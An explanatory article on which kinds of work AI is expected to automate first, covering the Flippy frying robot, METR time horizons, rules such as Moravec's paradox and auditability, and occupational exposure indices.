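# The order in which AI is expected to automate driving, restaurants, house building and administrative work

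## What it means to automate a kind of work

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends it to work that requires recognising speech, following a busy street scene or understanding a letter. People who forecast the effects of AI often picture a sequence that begins with driving, with cars and lorries moving through ordinary traffic with nobody at the controls. Machines then run restaurants, where they take orders, cook, serve and clean up. Later they build houses, from the foundations to the wiring. Last, whole bureaucracies work without clerks. In a tax office or an insurer's claims department, software receives applications, checks them, passes them between offices and makes the routine decisions.

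Any predicted order of automation presupposes that AI takes over work in stages. Tomasik argues for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay on the long-run consequences of AI. Tomasik expects AI to surpass people in many narrow fields before it surpasses them in all, and partial advances to upend society many times along the way, because companies turn a technology into a product as soon as it makes even modest gains. This argument supports automation in stages but gives no reason to expect restaurants to be automated before house building.

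The items in the sequence are also different kinds of things. Driving is a single activity, though a lorry driver's job includes more than driving. A restaurant is a business with cooks, waiters and a manager. A house is a product that several trades build, and a bureaucracy is an organisation that may employ thousands. Comparing them requires a smaller unit of work.

### Tasks and occupations

A task is one piece of work with its own result, such as taking an order or checking a form. An occupation is a set of tasks that one kind of worker does. A fry cook, for example, fills baskets with frozen potato, lowers them into hot oil, lifts them out in time, salts and portions the chips, and cleans the fryer.

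Economists often study automation task by task. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) sets out their usual model, in which a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever produces a unit of output at lower cost. Workers and machines can replace each other within a task, but one task cannot replace another, so a car factory cannot make up for missing brakes by welding more chassis. As machines improve or their prices fall, firms give them more tasks.

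Machines can take over most of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the job, because firms still need people for the remaining tasks. The work changes instead. Bank tellers, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, moved from handling cash to serving customers, and radiologists moved from reading films to planning interventions. Automation need not reduce the number of people in a job, since a cheaper service can attract enough new customers to raise employment, and new tasks can appear. Exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a given technology could do or help with, is therefore not a forecast of job losses.

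### The kinds of machine involved

Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, whereas in older software a programmer writes them out. Economists used to regard a task as routine, and so open to automation, if somebody could reduce it to explicit instructions. Software that derives implicit rules from large collections of data can also do some mental work that nobody managed to write down as instructions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that the division into routine and non-routine tasks no longer predicts well what AI will affect.

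A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data and usable for many kinds of work. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots, each of which can draft a letter, summarise a case file and write a computer program. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database, without a person dictating each step.

Robots are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically. Third Way, a US think tank, groups robots and self-driving cars as "embodied AI". In this sense, driving, restaurant work and house building require embodied AI, while much administrative work consists of reading, deciding and writing, which software can do without a body.

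### Four claims that forecasts mix up

When someone predicts that machines will drive, cook or build by a certain year, the prediction can mean at least four things.

| Claim | What has to be true | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible in a prepared setting | A machine does the work where its makers have arranged the surroundings and the materials | Whether it can deal with clutter, breakdowns and odd requests |
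| Feasible in ordinary settings | A machine does the work in the places where people do it now | Whether it is worth the money |
| Cost-competitive | The machine does the work at no more than the cost of a human worker | Whether businesses have the space, the trust and the legal permission to use it |
| Widely adopted | Machines do a large share of the work in practice | What becomes of the workers |

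The first two rows cover feasibility, which depends heavily on the conditions attached to it. Cost depends on the buyer as well as the machine. *Meet your new robot fry cooks* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives an example from a 2024 study by researchers at MIT and IBM. A small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, and visual inspection of the goods makes up 6% of their work. Using an AI system for the inspection would save about $14,000 a year, less than the system would cost to develop and maintain. The same system might be cost-competitive for a chain with hundreds of bakers, which could spread the development cost over a much larger saving.

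The rows are not a strict sequence. Adoption can begin before a machine is cost-competitive, for example when a restaurant that cannot find staff rents one that costs more than a cook would. Experience with later stages can also inform earlier ones. In a related scheme, Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides technical change into invention, innovation (turning the invention into a product), adoption, and diffusion (the changes in laws, organisations and habits that support adoption). Each step depends on the ones before it, but the earlier steps can progress only with feedback from the later ones.

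### A robot that fries chips

Flippy, a robot arm made by the Californian company Miso Robotics, shows how much the four claims can differ. Miso unveiled it in 2017 as a burger-flipping machine. Two years later, a version with fry baskets deep-fried 31,000 pounds of chicken tenders and potato at two baseball stadiums, according to Rogelberg. Frying a couple of products in bulk for a stadium crowd is closer to working in a prepared setting than to the daily work of a restaurant.

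In September 2020, the hamburger chain White Castle began testing Flippy in an ordinary kitchen, at one restaurant near Chicago. The trade magazine Restaurant Business said the pilot was "not without its bumps". Miso used the chain's feedback to build a second version that could also fill the baskets, and White Castle installed it in ten more restaurants in November 2021. People still packed the food and handed it to customers.

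Miso Robotics (2026) describes its current machine in an offering circular for investors. A vision system uses machine learning to identify the food in the input bins, such as chips or chicken tenders. The control system then sets the cooking time and the order of the jobs, and an arm hanging from an overhead rail moves the baskets. By March 2026 these robots had fried more than five million baskets in working restaurants, according to a company figure reported by Fast Casual (*Miso Robotics’ Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets*, 2026). Robots can therefore fry food in ordinary kitchens, at least with staff close by and a supplier to make repairs.

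Its cost is harder to judge because these figures come from Miso, which sells it. Rich Hull, Miso's chief executive, told Rogelberg that a restaurant pays about $5,000 a month, less than it would pay an equivalent human. Miso also counts savings on oil and wasted food, and extra sales from faster service. It estimated a restaurant's gain at over $75,000 a year in a November 2025 release on the trade site QSRweb, and at over $100,000 in the January 2026 circular, depending on sales.

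The fee is also a poor guide to what the machine costs to provide. Miso Robotics' *Form C-AR*, the company's annual report for 2025, shows revenue of $514,798 and a cost of goods sold of $1,426,907. Miso spent about $2.77 to supply each dollar's worth of product, before research, marketing and most other expenses, and investors covered the difference. Miso is young and has few customers, so that figure may fall. Hull says that an arm cost $80,000 to produce five years ago and now costs 80% less, or roughly $16,000. But until Miso can cover its costs at the present fee, the fee alone does not show that the robot fries chips more cheaply than a person.

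Adoption has fallen far short of the announcements. In February, Miso Robotics (2022) announced that White Castle would install its Flippy robot in 100 restaurants. In October 2023 the chain said it intended to have one in nearly a third of its roughly 350 restaurants, or about 115. In a June 2025 release on Business Wire, Miso counted 20 locations across all its customers. According to the offering circular, it had 14 units in use at the end of that year, at White Castle and one other customer. CaliBurger had given up its robots in late 2024, and Jack in the Box had removed its only one in November 2025. New customers have continued to appear, but installations were still unusual enough in November 2026 that local television news covered a restaurant in Great Falls, Montana, setting up a Flippy at its fryers (Shores, 2026, *Automation moves into the kitchen at Zesty Eatz in Great Falls*).

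The robot was frying at stadiums in 2019 and in a working restaurant in 2020. Six years later, it was still rare and its cost advantage was unproven. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that whether such machines are worth it under current economic conditions matters more than whether they are technically possible.

### When an occupation counts as fully automatable

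Surveys of experts have to specify which of these meanings they use. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Its instructions were to count an occupation as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply" than people do, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member. The instructions added, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

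This definition is demanding because the machines must do the whole occupation unaided, and do it better and for less money than people. Flippy does not make the fry cook's job fully automatable, since people still pack what it cooks. But the definition is also lenient, because it only requires that such machines could be built. If engineers could build one that did everything a fry cook does, the job would count as fully automatable even if no restaurant ever bought the machine.

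Grace and colleagues used a different test for single tasks. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced AI laboratories could, in less than a year, get a machine to do it if the laboratory chose to. This test doesn't compare anything with a worker's wage, so a date for a task in the survey means something different from a date for an occupation.

Careful wording may not be enough to keep the claims separate. The survey also asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and when every occupation would be fully automatable. In both cases machines had to be better and cheaper than people, and respondents were supposed to ignore adoption. Yet the combined forecasts put a 50% chance on the task milestone by 2047 and on the occupation milestone only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that some respondents may have considered adoption when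 answering about occupations, despite the instruction, or that respondents may have thought of physical work when they pictured occupations but not when they pictured tasks.

### What "first" can mean

A claim that machines will master one kind of work before another can also refer to either feasibility or adoption. A 2017 prediction that robots would be frying chips in restaurants by 2021 was right about feasibility, but wrong about adoption if it meant most restaurants.

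The order in which two kinds of work are automated can depend on whether we measure feasibility or adoption. Suppose a robot can fry chips in ordinary kitchens five years before software can check insurance claims reliably. Each new kitchen needs its own arm, rail, installation and repairs, while an insurer with working software can run more copies of it for little more than the price of the computing. The software might then be in wide use while the robot is still in a few dozen kitchens.

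Whether a kind of work counts as automated also depends on the unit being counted. Frying is one station in a kitchen, and a restaurant can give it to a robot such as Flippy while people do everything else. That is enough to count restaurants as automated if the unit is a task, but not if it is a whole restaurant running without staff. The stricter standard would also have to apply to driving, where a driverless car may still depend on people to clean it, charge it and rescue it when it gets stuck.

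## Why some work is expected to be automated before other work

Predictions that machines will drive before they cook, or cook before they build, rely on rules about which features make work easy to automate. Seven such rules are in common use. Each has a plausible argument and some exceptions, and they often lead to conflicting predictions. Most are about whether a machine could do the work, but the rules about checking the work and the consequences of mistakes are as much about whether people would choose to use the machine.

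### Routine work first

Economists' attempts to measure which tasks machines could take over arguably began with a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, according to a literature review by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The paper contrasts routine tasks with problem-solving and complex communication.

In one model, computers do only what programmers have instructed them to do, and programmers can write instructions only for work whose rules somebody can state. Computers will therefore replace people in routine tasks first, and in other tasks they will mostly help people work faster. This model matched the evidence about the kinds of workers employers wanted.

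Machine learning undermined the premise that a task can be automated only if someone can write down its rules, because the software derives its rules from examples. Levy and Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of work whose rules nobody could write down, but driverless cars now make such turns. Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates treated creative intelligence as a barrier to automation, but programs now produce illustrations in seconds.

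How open routine work is to automation by AI depends on whether it is mental or physical. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored US occupations for how open they are to automation by AI. The scores rose with the amount of routine mental work in an occupation but fell with the amount of routine manual work.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that perception and movement, which are easy for people, are hard for machines, while reasoning that people find hard is often easier for machines. This contrast between mental and physical work is known as Moravec's paradox.

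The usual explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection refined sight, balance and grip over hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have done algebra for only a few thousand. The human brain is therefore much better at seeing and moving than at algebra, so engineers have to meet a much higher standard to match people at those physical skills. If so, machines should take over desk work before manual work.

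Following an earlier essay by Ege Erdil, Schaal used how much people differ in an ability as a sign of how late it evolved. Some people are far better than others at mathematics or programming, but nearly everyone without a disability can pick up a cup. Schaal's index combines this variation with the amount of digital training data for a task, its dependence on tacit knowledge (know-how that people cannot easily put into words), and any advantage the brain has over artificial neural networks in learning it. Three AI models rated more than 19,000 tasks on these four factors. Management, science and engineering ranked as the most exposed fields, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.

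These scores show what the theory implies for each occupation, but they do not test it, because the AI models worked from a prompt that described the criteria and gave examples of each rating. Testing the theory would require comparing the ratings with a record of which tasks machines later took over.

Driving is an obvious problem for Moravec's paradox, the observation that seeing and moving are harder for computers than reasoning. Driving consists entirely of seeing and moving, yet driverless taxis already carry paying passengers. Perception has also proved easier than the paradox suggests. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, cites results showing that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, correctly answered 67% of questions about videos lasting between half an hour and an hour. Driving also requires little dexterity,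 since a car has only a steering wheel and pedals, while a cook or an electrician handles soft, slippery and half-hidden things. The paradox may now apply more to handling objects than to perception.

### Structured surroundings first

Work should be easier to automate when a machine has fewer different situations to handle. Fixed layouts, standard materials and the absence of strangers all reduce that number. By this argument, machines should take over factory work before restaurant kitchen work, and kitchen work before work on building sites. The Flippy robot fits this pattern, since it works at the fryers, where the equipment stays in one place, while people do the packing.

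The rule that work in predictable conditions is automated first is better for comparing one robot's job with another's than for comparing robots with software. Chatbots usually give sensible answers to requests on any subject, however they are worded or spelled, while most hamburger chains still employ cooks in kitchens that the company designed. Each new physical situation may require a movement that the robot has never made, whereas a language model answers every request by producing text.

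### Work with plentiful digital data first

Machine learning needs examples, and some kinds of work produce far more of them than others. Writers and programmers have put enormous amounts of text and code online, but nobody has recorded how hard plumbers grip a pipe on a similar scale. If more examples lead to better performance, software should learn to write and program before robots learn plumbing.

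Driving is again an exception, this time because progress has been slow. Tesla does not lack data, since it can collect recordings from its customers' cars. But METR's 2025 comparison found that Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly than AI in the other fields examined. Most recordings of traffic show nothing unusual, and training requires examples of the rare moments when something goes wrong.

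Training data doesn't have to come from people. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. This worked because a computer can determine the winner of a game of Go. Software that can score its own attempts can produce as many examples as it needs.

### Work that is easy to check first

Slatton's *AI follows auditability*, an essay written when the 2024 model GPT-4o was new, proposes that AI will spread from work that is easy to check to work that is hard to check. A buyer has to find out whether the work is any good, and so pays for the check as well as for the machine. Using AI saves money only if

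cost of the AI + cost of checking its work < cost of a person doing the work.

Suppose an accountant charges $500 to prepare a set of accounts, and an AI system does it for $5. If a second accountant charges $480 to check every entry before anyone will rely on the result, the saving is only $15. Someone who buys an AI-generated illustration can see at a glance whether it looks right, so they save nearly the whole fee.

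Slatton uses this argument to explain why AI produced art first and short pieces of code next. The essay also predicts that audiobook narration, non-literary translation and call centres whose staff follow a script will be automated early. Slatton expects people to keep doing finance, law and "deep software work", such as writing databases and file systems, until AI is "obviously superhuman".

Businesses, however, check only a sample of the work of people they know to be reliable, such as a bookkeeper they have employed for years. An AI system could also build up a record of reliability. If the second accountant in the example had to check only one set of accounts in a hundred, checking would cost an average of $4.80 a set, and the saving would rise to about $490. Work that is expensive to check may therefore be automated slowly at first and quickly later.

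Checking also matters during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and adjusts to score higher. This is easiest when a computer can do the scoring. Epoch AI analysed whether AI progress has accelerated and found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can verify an answer. METR's evaluations of November 2026 included some tasks that need human judgement. In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

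A computer can't always check work that a buyer can check easily. A customer can judge a picture at once, but no program can reliably score its beauty. Few people would want to read a compiler, which translates a programming language into instructions for the machine, line by line, but a computer can run thousands of test programs through it. AI agents had written imperfect C compilers by early 2026, which counts against Slatton's prediction about deep software.

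Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) fit this explanation better. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the training-run checks the company gave them, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs its finished models.

Slatton also gives novel writing as an exception to the rule. Reading a novel takes far less effort than writing one, but easy checking helps only once AI produces something worth checking. AI may still take a long time to write compelling novels, because doing so is very hard.

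### Work where mistakes are cheap first

A machine is worth using only if it saves its owner more than its mistakes cost. If a robot saves $2 on each job and gets one job in a thousand wrong, its mistakes must cost less than $2,000 each on average. Burning a batch of chips costs a few dollars, but a car crash can kill someone, so frying chips should be automated before driving. Slatton similarly argues that few people will trust AI with the large sums of money and legal liability involved in finance and law.

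This reasoning leaves out the mistakes that people make. Let *s* be the saving on each job, *m* the machine's error rate, *h* the human error rate and *L* the cost of an error. The machine is then worth using if

*s* + (*h* − *m*) × *L* > 0.

When mistakes cause large losses, they discourage automation until machines make fewer mistakes than people, and then encourage it. Human drivers cause many deaths, so a car that drives more safely than they do is valuable. This may help explain why companies have put so much money into driverless cars while so few restaurants have a frying robot.

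### Short tasks before long ones

Longer tasks have more steps, and so more chances to fail. If a task has *n* steps that each succeed independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

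A machine that gets 99% of its steps right will usually fail at a 100-step task. Cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it do tasks about ten times as long with the same overall success rate. A modest improvement in each step can therefore turn a machine that nearly always fails at long tasks into one that usually succeeds.

If a machine completes each step of a job correctly 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. But a job can still succeed if errors are corrected, as when a carpenter cuts a board too short and then cuts another one. If the machine or its supervisor notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, the effective success rate for each step rises to 99.9%, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to 90%.

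Errors may also come in clusters. Software that processes claims in 100 steps each might make no errors on nine claims out of ten, but have a 10% chance of error at every step of the tenth because its format is unfamiliar. Average reliability would still be 99% a step, but the software would complete about 90% of claims correctly, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 1% chance of error. Clustering can also make failures harder to fix, since a second attempt at the unfamiliar claim will probably fail too.

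The time a task takes people can, by itself, be a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. Calculating a payroll could take a roomful of clerks days, but companies have used computers to do it since the 1950s because ordinary software can carry out billions of simple steps without a mistake. Longer tasks tend to be harder to automate when each step requires some judgement that the machine might get wrong.

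### METR's time horizon

METR measures how well AI models complete longer tasks by estimating each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

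The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours. Agents typically finish several times faster than people. The professionals start each task without background knowledge, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project.

In METR's original data, the time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's figures for November 2026, when public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

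The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An estimated horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

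A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time they take people, may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily again above 30 minutes. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

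A success rate of 50% is also far too low for most paid work. On METR's software tasks, doubling a task's length typically multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. If that still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. The eight-minute figure is very rough, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

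METR looked at how GPT-5, a model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures therefore depended partly on the task, as in the example of the unfamiliar claims.

AI agents do worse in everyday work than in METR's tests. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated from METR's data to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's and Google's models should complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times the length OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the length Google found. Naam had to convert scores on another index into time horizons, so the exact multiples are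 doubtful. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's 2025 comparison estimated time horizons in other fields using nine existing sets of test tasks, and used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software. The estimates are out of date, but the differences between fields are still relevant to the order of automation.

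| Field | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Agents that operated a computer through its screen were about two years behind those that wrote software. They struggled partly with basic actions, and inaccurate mouse clicks occurred in 75% of the failures examined in one test. Time horizons on software tasks are therefore weak evidence of when an agent could do a clerk's job, which may involve clicking through several old programs.

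The difference in growth rates matters even more. At METR's estimate of 0.6 doublings a year, Tesla's software would become about eight times better in five years. A horizon that doubles every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold in that time. A gap this large could easily reverse an order based on today's abilities, though neither trend is certain to last that long.

None of the test sets covered cooking or building. METR expected all the tests to be easier than real work in the same field, and noted that they mostly left out the main skills of management and nursing.

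### From cars to bureaucracies

The popular sequence fits the rule about length better than it fits the others. A car journey usually lasts minutes or hours and has one driver. A restaurant must coordinate perhaps ten or twenty people through a day's service. A house takes months, and several trades have to arrive in the right order. A large bureaucracy runs for years with thousands of staff. If longer work lets more errors build up, and each handover between people is another step that can fail, then AI should automate driving first, restaurants second, house building third and bureaucracies last.

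This argument is a reconstruction. Slatton, Schaal and METR do not make it, and people who picture the sequence may have other reasons.

Much of a bureaucracy's work consists of separate cases. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. By the same reasoning, a tax office that checks a million returns does a short task a million times. Clerks often hand work to each other only because no single clerk can do everything, and software that handled a return from start to finish would not need those handovers. The steps in building a house depend more on each other, since the walls have to be up before anyone can wire them.

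Driving is a short task only if each trip counts as a separate task. If the public accepted one serious mistake in 10,000 hours on the road, each half-hour trip would have to go right 99.995% of the time. METR's main figure uses a 50% success rate, but a car that succeeded on only half its trips would be useless.

### Redesigning the work to suit the machine

All seven rules are based on how people do the work now, but businesses can change how it is done. A dishwasher cleans dishes without copying the movements of a person at a sink. Slatton observes that staff who take telephone orders for Domino's Pizza essentially fill in the online order form for the caller. If customers fill it in themselves, Domino's does not need a machine that understands speech. A tax office can likewise replace letters with a form that has fixed boxes, and a builder can have parts of a house made in a factory.

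Such changes can make automation more likely under several rules at once. An online form provides more structured input than a letter, leaves a digital record and is easier to check. Schaal describes a 2018 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues which found that machine learning could fully automate few occupations, and that firms would usually have to redesign jobs to benefit from it. According to Epoch AI's literature review, most methods of predicting automation leave out this redesign and rate only whether a machine could do the existing task.

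How much redesign speeds up automation depends largely on who controls the surroundings. A restaurant owner can rearrange the kitchen and shorten the menu. A government office can rewrite its forms, though this may require a change in the law, and some applicants will still need help from a person. A company that makes driverless cars cannot redesign the roads, which it shares with cyclists, lorries and other road users. Redesign should therefore speed up automation more in restaurants and offices than in driving.

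The table below ranks the four applications under each rule, with 1 for the work expected to be automated first. The ranks are rough judgements about the work as people do it now, and a different choice of restaurant or office could change some of them. Administrative work comes last in the popular sequence, but it ranks first outright under four of the seven rules. Driving ranks first only under the rule about length, and only if the unit is the whole operation.

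| Rule | Driving | Restaurant | House building | Administrative work | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work first | 3= | 2 | 3= | 1 | Offices work from written rules |
| Moravec's paradox | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Office work needs little dexterity, and a car has few controls |
| Structured surroundings first | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Forms and kitchens have fixed layouts, while a building site changes daily |
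| Plentiful digital data first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Offices keep files, and cars can carry cameras |
| Easy to check first | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Diners judge a meal at once, but checking a decision can mean rereading the file |
| Cheap mistakes first | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | An office can reverse many errors, but a crash can kill |
| Short tasks first, by whole operation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | A trip takes minutes or hours, and a bureaucracy runs for years |
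| Short tasks first, by single case | 3 | 1= | 4 | 1= | An order or a simple form takes minutes |

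## Measures of which jobs machines can do

Economists have tried to replace rough rankings like these with exposure indices, which score hundreds of occupations by how much of their work a technology could do or help with. An index can place a taxi driver, a waiter, a roofer and a claims clerk on one scale. Their scores depend heavily on which technology the index covers and what its makers count as doing a task.

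### How to build an exposure index

Most indices start from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor lists the tasks that make up each of about 900 occupations. Raters then score the tasks. In *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, for example, each expert saw the five most important tasks of five occupations and labelled each task on a four-step scale, from "not automatable today" to "completely automatable today". Other researchers have obtained scores from paid online workers, patents or language models.

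The next step is to weight each score by the share of working time that the task takes, and to add the results:

exposure of an occupation = sum over its tasks of (share of working time × rating).

An invented fast-food job has three tasks. Each is rated 1 if the technology can do it, 0.5 if it could do it with extra equipment or software, and 0 if it cannot.

| Task | Share of time | Rating for language models | Rating for robots |
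|---|---|---|---|
| Taking orders | 30% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frying | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Packing and cleaning | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure of the job | | 15% | 50% |

For language models the sum is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and for robots it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Without the weights, exposure to robots would be 33% instead of 50%, because frying is one of the three tasks. Researchers score a whole industry by averaging the scores of its occupations, weighted by the number of people in each.

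The robot's score for frying would fall to 0 if the raters pictured a cramped kitchen with no room for an overhead rail. The score for taking orders depends on whether the machine has to take the order alone or help a cashier take it faster. Averaging also hides how exposure is spread across tasks. A job scores 50% whether a machine does half the tasks completely or half of every task, though the worker is left with fewer kinds of work only in the first case.

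How exposure is spread across a job's tasks matters for employment. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Joshua Gans's essay on using exposure to forecast jobs, starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. An earlier paper by Gans and Avi Goldfarb suggests that employment in some jobs might change only once AI has reached every task to some degree.

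### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

The best-known early index is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers whether machines could fully automate each of 70 occupations, given the technology of the time. They then fitted a statistical model relating the answers to nine O*NET scores for abilities they thought machines lacked, in perception and handling objects, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of the remaining occupations, out of about 700, could be automated.

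| Occupation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Restaurant cooks | 96% |
| General office clerks | 96% |
| Waiters | 94% |
| Roofers | 90% |
| Taxi drivers | 89% |
| Fast-food cooks | 81% |
| Drivers of heavy lorries | 79% |
| Carpenters | 72% |
| Plumbers | 35% |
| Electricians | 15% |

These figures are roughly the chance that the researchers would have called an occupation automatable if they had been asked about it. They are often read as the chance that a job will disappear by some year, but they aren't tied to any date. The paper became famous for finding that about half of US employment was in occupations that scored above 70%.

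Some of the results are hard to believe. Restaurant cooks, who prepare many dishes, were rated more automatable than fast-food cooks, who prepare a few standard products in a kitchen designed for them. The model could not account for this difference because its only information about menus and kitchens came from the nine input scores. Estimates for the building trades range from 15% to 90%, which is a reason to doubt any single figure for house building.

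Melanie Arntz and colleagues reworked the estimates in 2016 using a survey of what individual workers do. People with the same job title do different mixtures of tasks, and many of them do something that is hard to automate. The estimated share of jobs at high risk fell to 9% across the rich countries of the OECD. Both estimates considered the same technology, so most of the gap between half and 9% came from analysing individual workers' tasks instead of whole occupations.

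### Exposure to language models

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues, presents an index of whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for a task. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. People familiar with the models rated the tasks, and so did GPT-4, an OpenAI model. According to Epoch AI, the two sets of ratings agreed closely.

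By this measure, 90% of the work in office and administrative jobs is exposed, as is 94% in computing and mathematics. The figures for management and sales are 91.3% and 62% (Euronews, 2026). Physical work scores 0 by definition. The index therefore puts office work far ahead of driving, cooking and building. It cannot rank those three against each other, and better robots would not change their scores.

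A score of 90% also doesn't mean that an office could do without its clerks. If software halved the time that every task in a benefits office takes, the office would be fully exposed, but its clerks would still work half their current hours or handle twice as many claims. The ratings are based on what language models could do in early 2023, and Briefly's *How did Anthropic measure AI's "theoretical capabilities" in the job market?* describes them as "outdated and heavily speculative educated guesses". Models have improved greatly since then, so the ratings probably understate what software could now do in an office.

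### How far the indices agree

Epoch AI compared several indices occupation by occupation and found little agreement. Of the indices designed for AI, the two that agreed most were one by Edward Felten and colleagues, which links AI test results to human abilities, and one by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which scores work activities against a checklist of what suits machine learning. Each explained only 8% of the variation in the other. The remaining AI indices were not correlated with each other.

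The indexes put different occupations at the top. Felten's has actuaries and financial examiners there, while Brynjolfsson's has concierges, brokerage clerks and morticians. Michael Webb's index, which matches the wording of AI patents to that of tasks, ranks laboratory technicians and power plant operators highly. The patents Webb used mostly predate generative AI and describe systems that sort or detect things, such as a machine that grades farm produce.

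Some disagreement between the indices is to be expected, because they may capture different parts of exposure. Patents record what inventors hoped to sell, while test results record what programs could do in a laboratory. Some indices could also be wrong, and comparing them would not show which. A forecaster who cites one index to support an order could usually have found another that supports a different order. The indices do agree that managers and professionals are more exposed to AI than they were to older kinds of automation.

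### Anthropic's robot study

Few of these indices dealt well with robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), published on 30 September, is an attempt to fill that gap. Anthropic counts driverless cars as robots. Its language model, Claude, helped to assess about 19,000 tasks in about 900 occupations. Nakamura (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese account of the study, lists the settings in which a robot might be able to do each task:

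- a place arranged specially for robots, such as an assembly line;
- a tidy workplace shared with people, such as a warehouse;
- a place where conditions keep changing, such as a street.

A task that robots cannot do even in the first setting makes a fourth level and counts as unexposed.

Physical tasks take up 46% of US working time, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능* (Choi, 2026), a Korean report on the study. Robots can do 74% of that physical work in at least one setting, which works out to 34% of all working time. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to automation, but nursing and general repair work are not, because current robots can do little of either even in a highly controlled setting.

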